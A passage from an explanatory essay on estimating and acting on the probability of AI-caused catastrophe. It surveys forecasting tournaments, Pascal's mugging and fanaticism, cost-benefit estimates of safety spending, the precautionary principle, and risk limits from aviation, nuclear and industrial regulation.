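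Another method, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting one another's estimates, so forecasts for 2100 can be scored now. It did as well as ordinary scoring on questions about Covid policies. But the tournament's medians are now public, and a forecaster can score well by staying close to them. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that estimates may converge in this way without any new evidence.

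### Forecasts as accountable statements

Hickman would rely on shorter-term questions. She argues that people who keep being surprised by how fast AI improves should be trusted less when they dismiss it as hype. *Improving judgments of existential risk* similarly suggests scoring forecasts of events that might lead to a catastrophe. This is a good way to find out who understands AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of AI milestones, provided that the milestones matter. They complain that Metaculus's forecast of a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 was really about graduate exams. But short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of existential risk in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, so for now a good record is little help in deciding whose P(doom) to believe.

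Hickman's claim that numbers make disagreements clearer is more convincing. She imagines two people, one who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and one who puts it at 10%. The first thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives the attack an 80% chance and would raise the estimate to 10.2%.

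The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, already comes to one in 100,000, which is ten times the risk this person claims to see. Hickman seems not to have noticed the mistake, but it supports her argument, because nobody could have found it if the same person had called the risk "negligible" and promised to be "more concerned" after an attack.

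### What a government must be able to explain

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is about legitimacy. If a government banned companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, some people would lose far more than others. They think the government may ask for that sacrifice only if it can explain the probability behind the ban. They say a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

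They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high P(doom) can signal commitment to the AI safety community. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think those who demand restrictions carry the burden of proof. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that make sense under a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

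A reader objected under the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk", which is itself a claim about the probability of an unprecedented event. Hickman asks how large the increase would be. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay, but there are no past cases of AI extinction to support it, just as there are none to support a high P(doom).

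In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander attacks a cruder version of the argument, which says that nobody has any idea what will happen, so everything will be fine. He is responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press and that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities. Alexander's counterexample is a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. There is no base rate for that either, but nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving "kill everyone" a 1% chance wouldn't help, because the ship would look safer if the list were simply made longer.

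Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this mistake outright, since they want governments to do something. But they ask that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible. A smoke alarm would fail that test, because it is a waste of money in a house that can't catch fire. Any policy whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe fails too, even if the catastrophe is quite likely. A policy meant to suit a range of estimates should also work well if the highest estimates are right.

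The argument about legitimacy is harder to answer. People can reasonably expect an explanation, and "the median researcher said 5%" is a weak one, but governments can't always wait for a better one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. The engineers who opposed the launch had no large statistical trials to cite, and their managers still had to choose between launching and waiting. Because doing nothing is also a choice, people who manage risks often work with rough and disputed probabilities.

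A government that lets companies build superintelligence exposes everyone to whatever risk it carries, and reasonable people can reject the claim that this risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle therefore favours permission only if it is worse for the state to impose a restriction than to allow a danger. Many liberals believe this, but it is a view about the role of the state, not evidence about AI.

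### Does every decision imply a probability?

Suppose a $1 billion programme would prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If decisions depend only on expected costs, the programme is worth funding when the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%. A government that refuses to fund it is acting as if the chance were lower, even if its ministers say that nobody can know the chance.

Tetlock and colleagues use this point against the risk theorist Nassim Taleb, who dismissed their research as a "masquerade" because it can't measure extreme risks. Taleb and his co-authors favour strong precautions against threats to whole systems, but they admit that some alarms are frivolous. Telling a frivolous alarm from a serious one requires judging how probable the harm is, even if nobody states the probability. Without that judgement, anyone with a frightening story about genetically modified crops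 could veto them.

How many false alarms to accept is a separate question for policymakers. On Tetlock and colleagues' illustrative curves, superforecasters who want to catch 84% of real threats must accept false alarms in 50% of harmless cases, compared with 67% for ordinary forecasters. To catch 99%, the figures are 90% and 96%, so skill makes little difference when the goal is to miss almost no threats.

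A decision is still weaker evidence of someone's probability estimate than this argument implies. If the programme removed only 5% of the risk, it would be worth its cost only if the chance of disaster were above 2%. A minister who rejects it may think that disaster is unlikely, that the programme won't work, or that the state has no right to impose it.

In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani proposes that people do without probabilities and instead suggest ideas, criticise them, suggest better ones and choose whichever survives. Good committees work this way, and the method may produce a plan that nobody had thought of at the start. But when one critic calls a plan too risky and another calls it too expensive, they disagree partly about how likely the danger is.

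P(doom) also isn't quite the number a government needs, as another comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains. If everyone were sure that engineers could deflect any asteroid, they would put the chance of an impact close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be foolish. Likewise, someone may put the risk from AI at 1% because she expects strict regulation. A government deciding whether to regulate needs her estimates with and without regulation. The commenter doubts that anyone can define AI development without safety work, since companies need their products to do what customers want. Comparing two specific policies avoids that problem, although both estimates would still be guesses.

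### Working with a range

Under deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, the evidence does not single out one probability. One response is to keep a range of probabilities and check whether the same choice is best across the whole range. Suppose the range for AI catastrophe this century is 0.1% to 30%. The thresholds in the table are invented.

| The policy is worth its cost if the chance is above | At 0.1% | At 30% | Does the range settle the matter? |
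|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Worth it | Worth it | Yes, adopt it |
| 1% | Not worth it | Worth it | No |
| 10% | Not worth it | Worth it | No |
| 50% | Not worth it | Not worth it | Yes, reject it |

The range can justify precautions with few drawbacks and rule out measures that make sense only if catastrophe is more likely than not. It is also inconsistent with claims that doom is practically impossible or almost certain. It can't settle the cases in between, which probably include most of the policies that people argue about. It also can't show whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear war, to which superforecasters gave a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100.

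Research is one of the cheaper responses to a possible danger. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that urgent investigation is justified if there is even a 1% chance that people will develop, within a decade, a technology they can't be confident of surviving. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% could agree, because people are much more likely to build a technology of uncertain safety than to die from it.

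Replacing the range with its midpoint gives a number that depends on the method, as averaging forecasts does. The midpoint between 0.1% and 30% is 15% on an ordinary scale and 1.7% on a logarithmic one, and under deep uncertainty there is no evidence to decide between them.

A commenter on *Probabilities prioritization and Bayesian mindset* suggests that decision-makers can often ignore the initial probability estimate and look for ways to halve it. This works for choosing between two safety measures that cost the same. It doesn't show whether either is worth the money, since halving a 30% risk removes 15 percentage points, while halving a 0.1% risk removes only 0.05.

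The ends of the range need justifying too. titotal points out that someone with no idea how many people live in Tanzania can still be sure the answer lies between ten thousand and a billion, but probabilities have no such natural limits. When AI experts estimated the chance of extinction within five years, their answers ran from one in ten to one in 100 billion. If the range for this century went down that far, it wouldn't settle whether to adopt even the cheapest policy in the table.

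### When a reassuring argument may be wrong

There is a general reason to distrust extremely low estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is a conditional probability, because it assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

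P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The total is:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

That is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

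A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Errors can enter through the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

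The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. If that risk were one in ten, the total risk would be one in 10,000, but if it were one in a billion, the total would not change. Ord and colleagues say that in their main example "we really have very little idea" what this number should be.

In the particle collider example, some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York or the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the moon or stars. One analysis for the New York machine put the chance of a strange-matter disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000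 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

In 2005, after the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't survived. They corrected for this and found an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't mean that the danger is real.

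Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered three arguments that the larger collider was safe, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. Any black holes it made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped similar ones produced by cosmic rays and survived. If they were stable and uncharged, either they would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The paper by Giddings and Mangano gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, a number so small that few arguments are reliable enough to support it.

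Ord and colleagues praised the three-part argument but still wanted more analysis. If 1,000 expected deaths were the most the world should accept, and the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good basis for assuming that. They also answered the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way a pencil could destroy the world, so dropping one seems no more dangerous than holding it.

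With AI, the formula matters most to very confident people. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million because she expects AI to remain a tool without goals of its own. If there is a 1% chance that she is wrong, the risk in that case must be below one in 10,000 for her total to stay near one in a million. She needs a separate reason to believe the risk is that low, just as Giddings and Mangano needed their second and third arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can be used to estimate its own chance of being wrong, so the corrected figure is always partly a guess. They are right, but a rough guess is enough to show that her original figure was too confident.

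The formula hardly changes an estimate of 5%, but it lowers very high estimates. Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate of doom leaves a 0.01% chance that things turn out well. If his argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and doom is 50% likely if the argument is flawed, the chance of a good outcome rises to about 0.5%, fifty times as high.

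## How much weight should a small chance of an enormous loss get?

Two people can agree that AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction and still disagree about how much to give up to reduce it. The standard approach is to choose the option with the highest expected value. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, imagines one charity that is certain to save one person and another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second will probably save nobody, but its expected value is higher because it saves ten people on average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a version of this rule is the prevailing theory of rational choice, though unlimited values are one of its main difficulties.

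### Counting people who don't exist yet

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied expected value to extinction in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives (ten million billion). Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then save this many lives on average:

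10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million

On these numbers, a government should prefer that tiny reduction in risk to saving a million people for certain. Bostrom also considered a future in which digital minds spread through space, and he thought that future could hold 10⁵² lives.

His argument treats the absence of a future person as a loss comparable to a death. Many people reject that. Someone who counts only the 8 billion people now alive would value the same reduction at 80 lives.

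It also assumes that value keeps adding up without limit, so a large enough future can make up for almost any small probability. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of saving them is worth as much as saving a trillion lives for certain. Nobody could have evidence that an action's chance of success is one in 10⁴⁰ rather than one in 10⁵⁰, yet the choice would depend on the difference.

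### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the French mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return double the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer, and finally promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal hands over the wallet, because even a one in ten quadrillion chance that the mugger keeps this promise is worth 100 happy days on average.

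Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable. If he thinks a promise ten times as large is a tenth as likely to be kept, raising the offer doesn't increase its expected value. But the expected value rule doesn't require credences to fall that fast, and Cromwell's rule prevents Pascal from assigning the promise a probability of zero.

Someone who thinks Pascal should pay the mugger accepts *fanaticism*, the view that even a tiny chance of a great enough good can outweigh any certain good. Most people find that absurd, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why fanaticism is hard to avoid.

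In their story, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving her ten years, and she accepts. He then offers 100 years at 0.999², or about 99.8%, and keeps multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks excellent. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and she dies that night.

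She could avoid this by refusing one of the swaps, but then she must turn down a vastly longer life to avoid a tiny extra risk, however large the prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. She could instead say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last isn't better than the first, which means "better than" doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next. If she rejects both options, she has to accept the last ticket.

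### Accepting fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that a tiny chance of an enormous gain can be worth more than a certain but modest one. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria or to fund research into computers made of an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson admits that his intuition favours the malaria charity, but he doesn't trust it because people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

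These mistakes show that people handle small probabilities badly, but not that giving up the sure thing is right at one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson needs an argument for that claim, and he gives several that don't assume the expected value rule.

One of them, which Kosonen also explains, involves a distant planet that we can't affect. Suppose you can create one happy life for certain or take a 19% chance of creating ten. The planet has a 19% chance of containing no happy lives and a 9% chance of each number from one to nine. The gamble succeeds if and only if the planet has none. The table gives the chance of each total number of happy lives, including those on the planet.

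| Happy lives in total | If you play safe | If you gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 9 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 9% | 19% |

The gamble is clearly better for the two places together, because it moves ten percentage points of probability from the worst total to the best. If a planet you can't affect shouldn't influence your choice, the gamble was also better before you heard about the planet. With a long enough list of possibilities for the planet, the same reasoning favours a one in a trillion chance of slightly more than a trillion lives.

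This is a powerful argument, but Kosonen points out that its premises contradict each other if the rule about distant places also covers gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes.

Gambles of that kind are a problem for fanaticism too. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is two lives if that happens on the first toss, four on the second, eight on the third and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite. A player who follows expected value would prefer the game to any fixed number of lives, so whatever she won, she would trade it for another go. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every fanatical theory leads to a game like this, unless it rejects the principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

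Fanatics must also prefer even the smallest chance of an infinite good to any finite good. This makes fanaticism a poor basis for prioritizing AI risk. A fanatic who found a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of creating infinitely many happy lives would have to pursue it instead of working on a 10% risk of extinction, unless that work had a better chance of securing something infinite.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

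In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The idea goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714. Monton argues that people live only once and make too few decisions for their long shots to average out. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and some of their long shots will succeed. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that all but the most risk-averse people would choose to follow expected value across a long series of decisions. That reasoning suits malaria charities better than efforts to prevent extinction, which all bear on a single, unrepeatable event.

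Anyone who ignores tiny probabilities has to set a limit below which they don't count. The Comte de Buffon, an eighteenth-century French naturalist, suggested one in 10,000, because healthy 56-year-old men had roughly that chance of dying within a day and ignored it. Monton's limit is about one in two quadrillion. A one in a million chance of preventing extinction is therefore important under Monton's limit but worthless under Buffon's.

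The limit also depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. Ten years of happy life could play out in countless ways, each with a probability below any limit, so a careless version of the rule would ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of each gamble, except to break ties. Under the repaired rule, a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives just below the limit is still no better than a chance of creating one life just above it, even if the two chances differ by less than a trillionth of a percent. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version either still gives fanatical verdicts or leads people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

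The rule has a more practical fault when many people contribute to the same goal. Suppose a million donors could each reduce the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, and everyone ignores chances below one in a billion. Each donor would conclude that giving is pointless, although their donations together would reduce the risk by one in a million.

### Putting a limit on value

Another way to resist the mugger is to say that there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. If each extra year of happy life adds less value than the last, and the total never passes some ceiling, no promised reward can make up for a small enough chance of getting it.

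Beckstead and Thomas use a coin toss to show a problem with putting a ceiling on value. Option A gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If ten billion years is already close enough to the ceiling, the extra years add less value than the extra second of misery takes away, so A is better, though hardly anyone would choose it.

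A limit on value is meant to stop people from chasing unlikely possibilities, but it can also lead them to chase one, because it can make the value of helping people depend on ancient history. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was wonderful too. If the historians are right, total value is already near the limit, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. So it could be better to choose an action that helps only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a miserable past is true.

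A ceiling on value is easier to accept for money or the length of one person's life than for other people's lives, since the billionth person to die in a disaster loses as much as the first. But even under a ceiling that made Bostrom's 10⁵² lives hardly better than 10¹⁶, the deaths of 8 billion people could still matter enormously.

### Is AI risk a Pascal's mugging?

If the estimates from surveys are even roughly right, an AI catastrophe is far more likely than the mugger telling the truth. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, which is above Buffon's limit and trillions of times Monton's. People routinely take precautions against dangers of this size. Wearing a seat belt, for example, isn't considered fanatical, though only about one American in a hundred dies in a car accident.

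The evidence is different too. Pascal has only the mugger's word, and the mugger can promise whatever prize it takes to persuade him. The 8 billion people who could die in an AI catastrophe already exist, and critics can examine the arguments for expecting one. If those arguments are bad, critics can reply that the probability is low, which is an ordinary disagreement about AI.

The resemblance is closer when someone asks what a single action can achieve. In the table, the reduction from the billion-dollar programme is an assumption, and the donor's share of it is proportional to her gift.

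| Action | Reduction in extinction risk | Expected lives saved, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a 1% risk completely | 1 in 100 | 80 million |
| Spend $1 billion on a safety programme | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Give $1,000 to that programme | 1 in a trillion | 0.008 |

MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Hilary Greaves have defended pursuing small reductions in risk by pointing out that people wear seat belts and helmets against tiny risks. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, agrees that this isn't fanatical but denies that it justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge payoff. People give up almost nothing by wearing a seat belt, far less than a career or a fortune, and wearing one on every trip noticeably reduces their overall risk of dying on the road.

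Whether an action is a long shot also depends on whether someone judges it alone or as part of a larger effort. The $1,000 gift looks hopeless alone but sensible as part of a programme, just as wearing a seat belt is unlikely to matter on any one trip but makes sense over a lifetime of driving. This argument supports the gift only if the programme as a whole reduces the risk.

### What a billion dollars might buy

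The programme in the table costs $1 billion and saves an expected 8,000 lives, which is $125,000 per life. American government agencies approve safety measures that cost up to about $10 million per life saved, so the programme is well within their limit. A donor might still save more lives per dollar elsewhere. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate by GiveWell, which evaluates charities, that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents a child's death for every $3,710 it receives, about 1/34 of the programme's cost per life.

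Including Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives would lower the programme's cost to ten cents per life. Even without counting future people, 80 million expected deaths are enough to justify treating a 1% risk of extinction as a serious problem. But on these numbers, the case for giving to AI safety instead of buying malaria nets depends on counting them.

This calculation assumes that the programme lowers the risk by one in a million, which nobody has measured. If the true reduction is one in a billion, each life costs $125 million and the programme fails the American test. The programme might even raise the risk, for instance if a safety technique makes a dangerous product easier to sell. If it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the average reduction is only one in five million and the cost per life rises to $625,000. If the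 two chances are equal, the average reduction is zero.

### How much should a country spend?

The economist Charles Jones tries to answer this for the United States without counting future people. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up roughly 4% of a year's GDP through reduced economic activity. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth:

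0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so this is more than a year's income. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive, it comes to between 5% and 10% of income each year. That would be the most it is worth paying to remove the whole risk, and actual spending would remove only part of it.

Jones's model therefore adds an assumption about how well spending works. A typical person has income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a ten-year period, with a probability δ(x) that falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximise:

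u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V

Here u is the benefit of consumption now, V is the value of the life that remains afterwards, and β discounts V because it comes later. In the main case, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and half of that risk can't be removed however much is spent. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Jones treats these numbers as guesses and tries many others.

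| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, mainly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying he can't give the exact number.

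The main result is hard to reconcile with the model's own assumptions. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would remove a quarter of a 1% risk. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce the risk most, would return less than half their cost. The March 2025 draft seems to measure the value of life in single years of income but spending as a share of ten years' income, which makes the benefit look ten times too large. If so, the 8.3% in the table corresponds to a 5% risk, and at a 1% risk the model's optimal spending would be zero.

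Neither the $100,000 per person nor the general method depends on this mistake. But the answer for a 1% risk then depends on how much the first dollars reduce the risk. In Jones's main case, the first $1 billion of American spending lowers it by about one in 8 million. If that spending lowered the risk by one in a million, as in the earlier example, it would save 335 expected lives among Americans alone, at about $3 million each, and easily pass the $10 million test.

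Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on prevention than governments undertake, even if it counts only people now alive. Measures that cut the risk of everyone's death by 0.1 percentage points would save about 335,000 American lives in expectation, worth more than $3 trillion at $10 million each.

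They also think this is the right argument to make in a democracy. A government that followed Bostrom's arithmetic could demand almost any sacrifice from its citizens for people who might live in a million years, and voters could reasonably refuse. Under cost-benefit analysis, voters only have to apply to extinction the standard they already apply to road safety. The government also has a point at which to stop, because further cuts in the risk eventually cost more than the value placed on the lives they save.

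### Does high risk make the future worth less?

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the enormous value that Bostrom's argument gives to the future. People who worry about extinction often think the risk is high, and a civilisation that faces a high risk in every century probably won't last long. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he starts from a simple model in which every century carries the same risk of extinction r, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then:

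v × (1 − r) / r

If r is 20%, humanity can expect four more centuries. Eliminating this century's risk would add v, the value of one century, and would add the same amount if r were 1% or 50%. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel out.

If ten billion people live in each century and r is 20%, the model implies that lowering this century's risk by one in a million saves 50,000 expected lives. The same reduction would save ten billion using Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives.

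Supporters of Bostrom's argument usually reply that the danger is temporary. If humanity survives the invention of superintelligence, a well-designed AI might help keep later risks close to zero, and the future could be immensely long. Thorstad answers that the risk would have to fall very far and stay low for a very long time, and that the arguments for expecting this are weak. He is right to ask for stronger ones. But someone who gives a future of 10¹⁶ lives just a 1% chance would still expect the same small reduction in risk to save 100 million lives, so they would have to be far more doubtful about a safe future to defeat Bostrom's argument.

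Thorstad also thinks that common calculations misstate how much risk an action removes. Bostrom's one in 100 million is a change in the chance that humanity survives for the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. An action can add that much only if humanity's chance of lasting that long is at least one in 100 million afterwards, which requires the risk to average less than about two in a million per century. A safety programme acts mainly on this century's risk, so anyone who treats a cut in that risk as an equal cut in the risk over all time is assuming that later centuries are almost perfectly safe. Bostrom also assumes that people will fill the space available, although birth rates are falling in much of the world.

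These objections reduce the value of the future but not the value of the 8 billion people now alive. The arguments of Jones, Shulman and Thornley don't depend on what happens after this century, so the objections don't weaken them.

### Precaution against catastrophe

Some people would rather not multiply probabilities by values. They favour precautionary principles, under which governments should act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it is real. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised such principles for much of his career, although he accepts some of them for catastrophic risks.

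In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argues that the strongest version of the precautionary principle, which forbids any step that might cause serious harm, rules out every option, including doing nothing. Nuclear power might cause a meltdown, but giving it up might mean burning more coal, which also kills people. A regulator who followed the principle consistently could neither permit a nuclear power station nor ban one. Sunstein argues that people miss this because they see only some of the risks, usually the new or frightening ones.

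The same thing happens with AI, because a ban also has a non-zero chance of ending in extinction, for instance in a pandemic that AI could have stopped. A principle that forbids any action that might end in extinction would therefore forbid both building a new model and banning it.

Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) defends a narrower principle for catastrophic harm. Its mildest form requires only that governments take the expected value of unlikely disasters seriously, because people tend to neglect dangers they have never experienced. A more demanding form adds a safety margin, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance to avoid ruin even though the premiums exceed her expected payout. The comparison supports spending more than the expected loss to avoid extinction, but the money has to go on prevention because nobody would be left to compensate.

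The most demanding rule is *maximin*, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein thinks it can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much. Used more widely, it would keep people from crossing the road, because they could be killed. It also gives no way to choose between two options that could both end in extinction, even if extinction is very unlikely under one of them.

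A workable rule therefore needs a threshold of evidence or probability that separates serious dangers from merely imaginable ones. It could require a mechanism that experts have examined and failed to rule out, or a probability above a stated level, as some industries do when they set limits on tolerable risk. Lila Ibrahim's "not zero" would not meet such a threshold, while Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" probably would if regulators accepted it. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% would justify precautions against extinction if the threshold were 0.1%, but not if it were 1%.

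## What chance of catastrophe would be acceptable in return for the benefits?

Regulators of factories, reactors and aircraft already set the kind of risk limit that a precautionary rule for AI would need. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is about a hundred times too high by British standards for industrial hazards. AI has no agreed limit, and estimates of the acceptable risk that also count what AI might add to incomes and lifespans range from zero to 97%.

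### Limits in other industries

Britain's Health and Safety Executive said in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that an industrial hazard should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. For workers, who are paid and have some choice about the job, the limit is 1 in 1,000. Below about 1 in a million per year, the regulator doesn't usually ask for further improvements. Between these levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth.

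The American nuclear regulator wants reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. It also aims for less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of running a reactor.

Aviation authorities want each kind of catastrophic failure in an airliner to have a chance of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. According to European guidance, this limit is based on past records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million flight hours. The authorities wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, so they divided one in ten million by a hundred.

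To compare a P(doom) with a yearly limit, we can spread it evenly over its period. If the risk is r each year, the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − r)¹⁰. For a 10% risk over ten years:

r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% a year

Extinction would kill everyone, so this is also each person's own yearly risk of dying that way.

| Estimate of extinction through AI | Equivalent yearly risk | Compared with 1 in 10,000 |
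|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger: more than 10% within a decade | More than 1.05% | More than 105 times as high |
| Median AI expert, 2022: 3% by 2100 | 0.039% | About 4 times as high |
| Median superforecaster, 2022: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | About half |

The superforecasters' figure is within the British limit, but it is about fifty times the level at which the regulator stops asking for improvements. The limit is also generous for extinction, because it is based only on the risk to one person. The regulator is stricter about accidents that kill many people at once, and considers it intolerable for an accident that kills 50 or more people to have a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year. If the permitted chance shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths would be about one in 800 billion a year, though the rule wasn't designed for extinction.

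Axios pointed out that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane. But an engineer's estimate of 10% would rest on much better evidence than an AI researcher's. Engineers can run a pump until it breaks, record how long it lasted, and combine the failure rates of many parts. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. AI developers have no list of parts with known failure rates, and a thousand copies of one model would not fail independently because they share its flaws.

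Engineers can also correct their estimates from experience. Commercial reactors have run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, and five have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 years of operation, a higher rate than the American target. Estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction can't be corrected this way, because there is no record of such extinctions to check them against.

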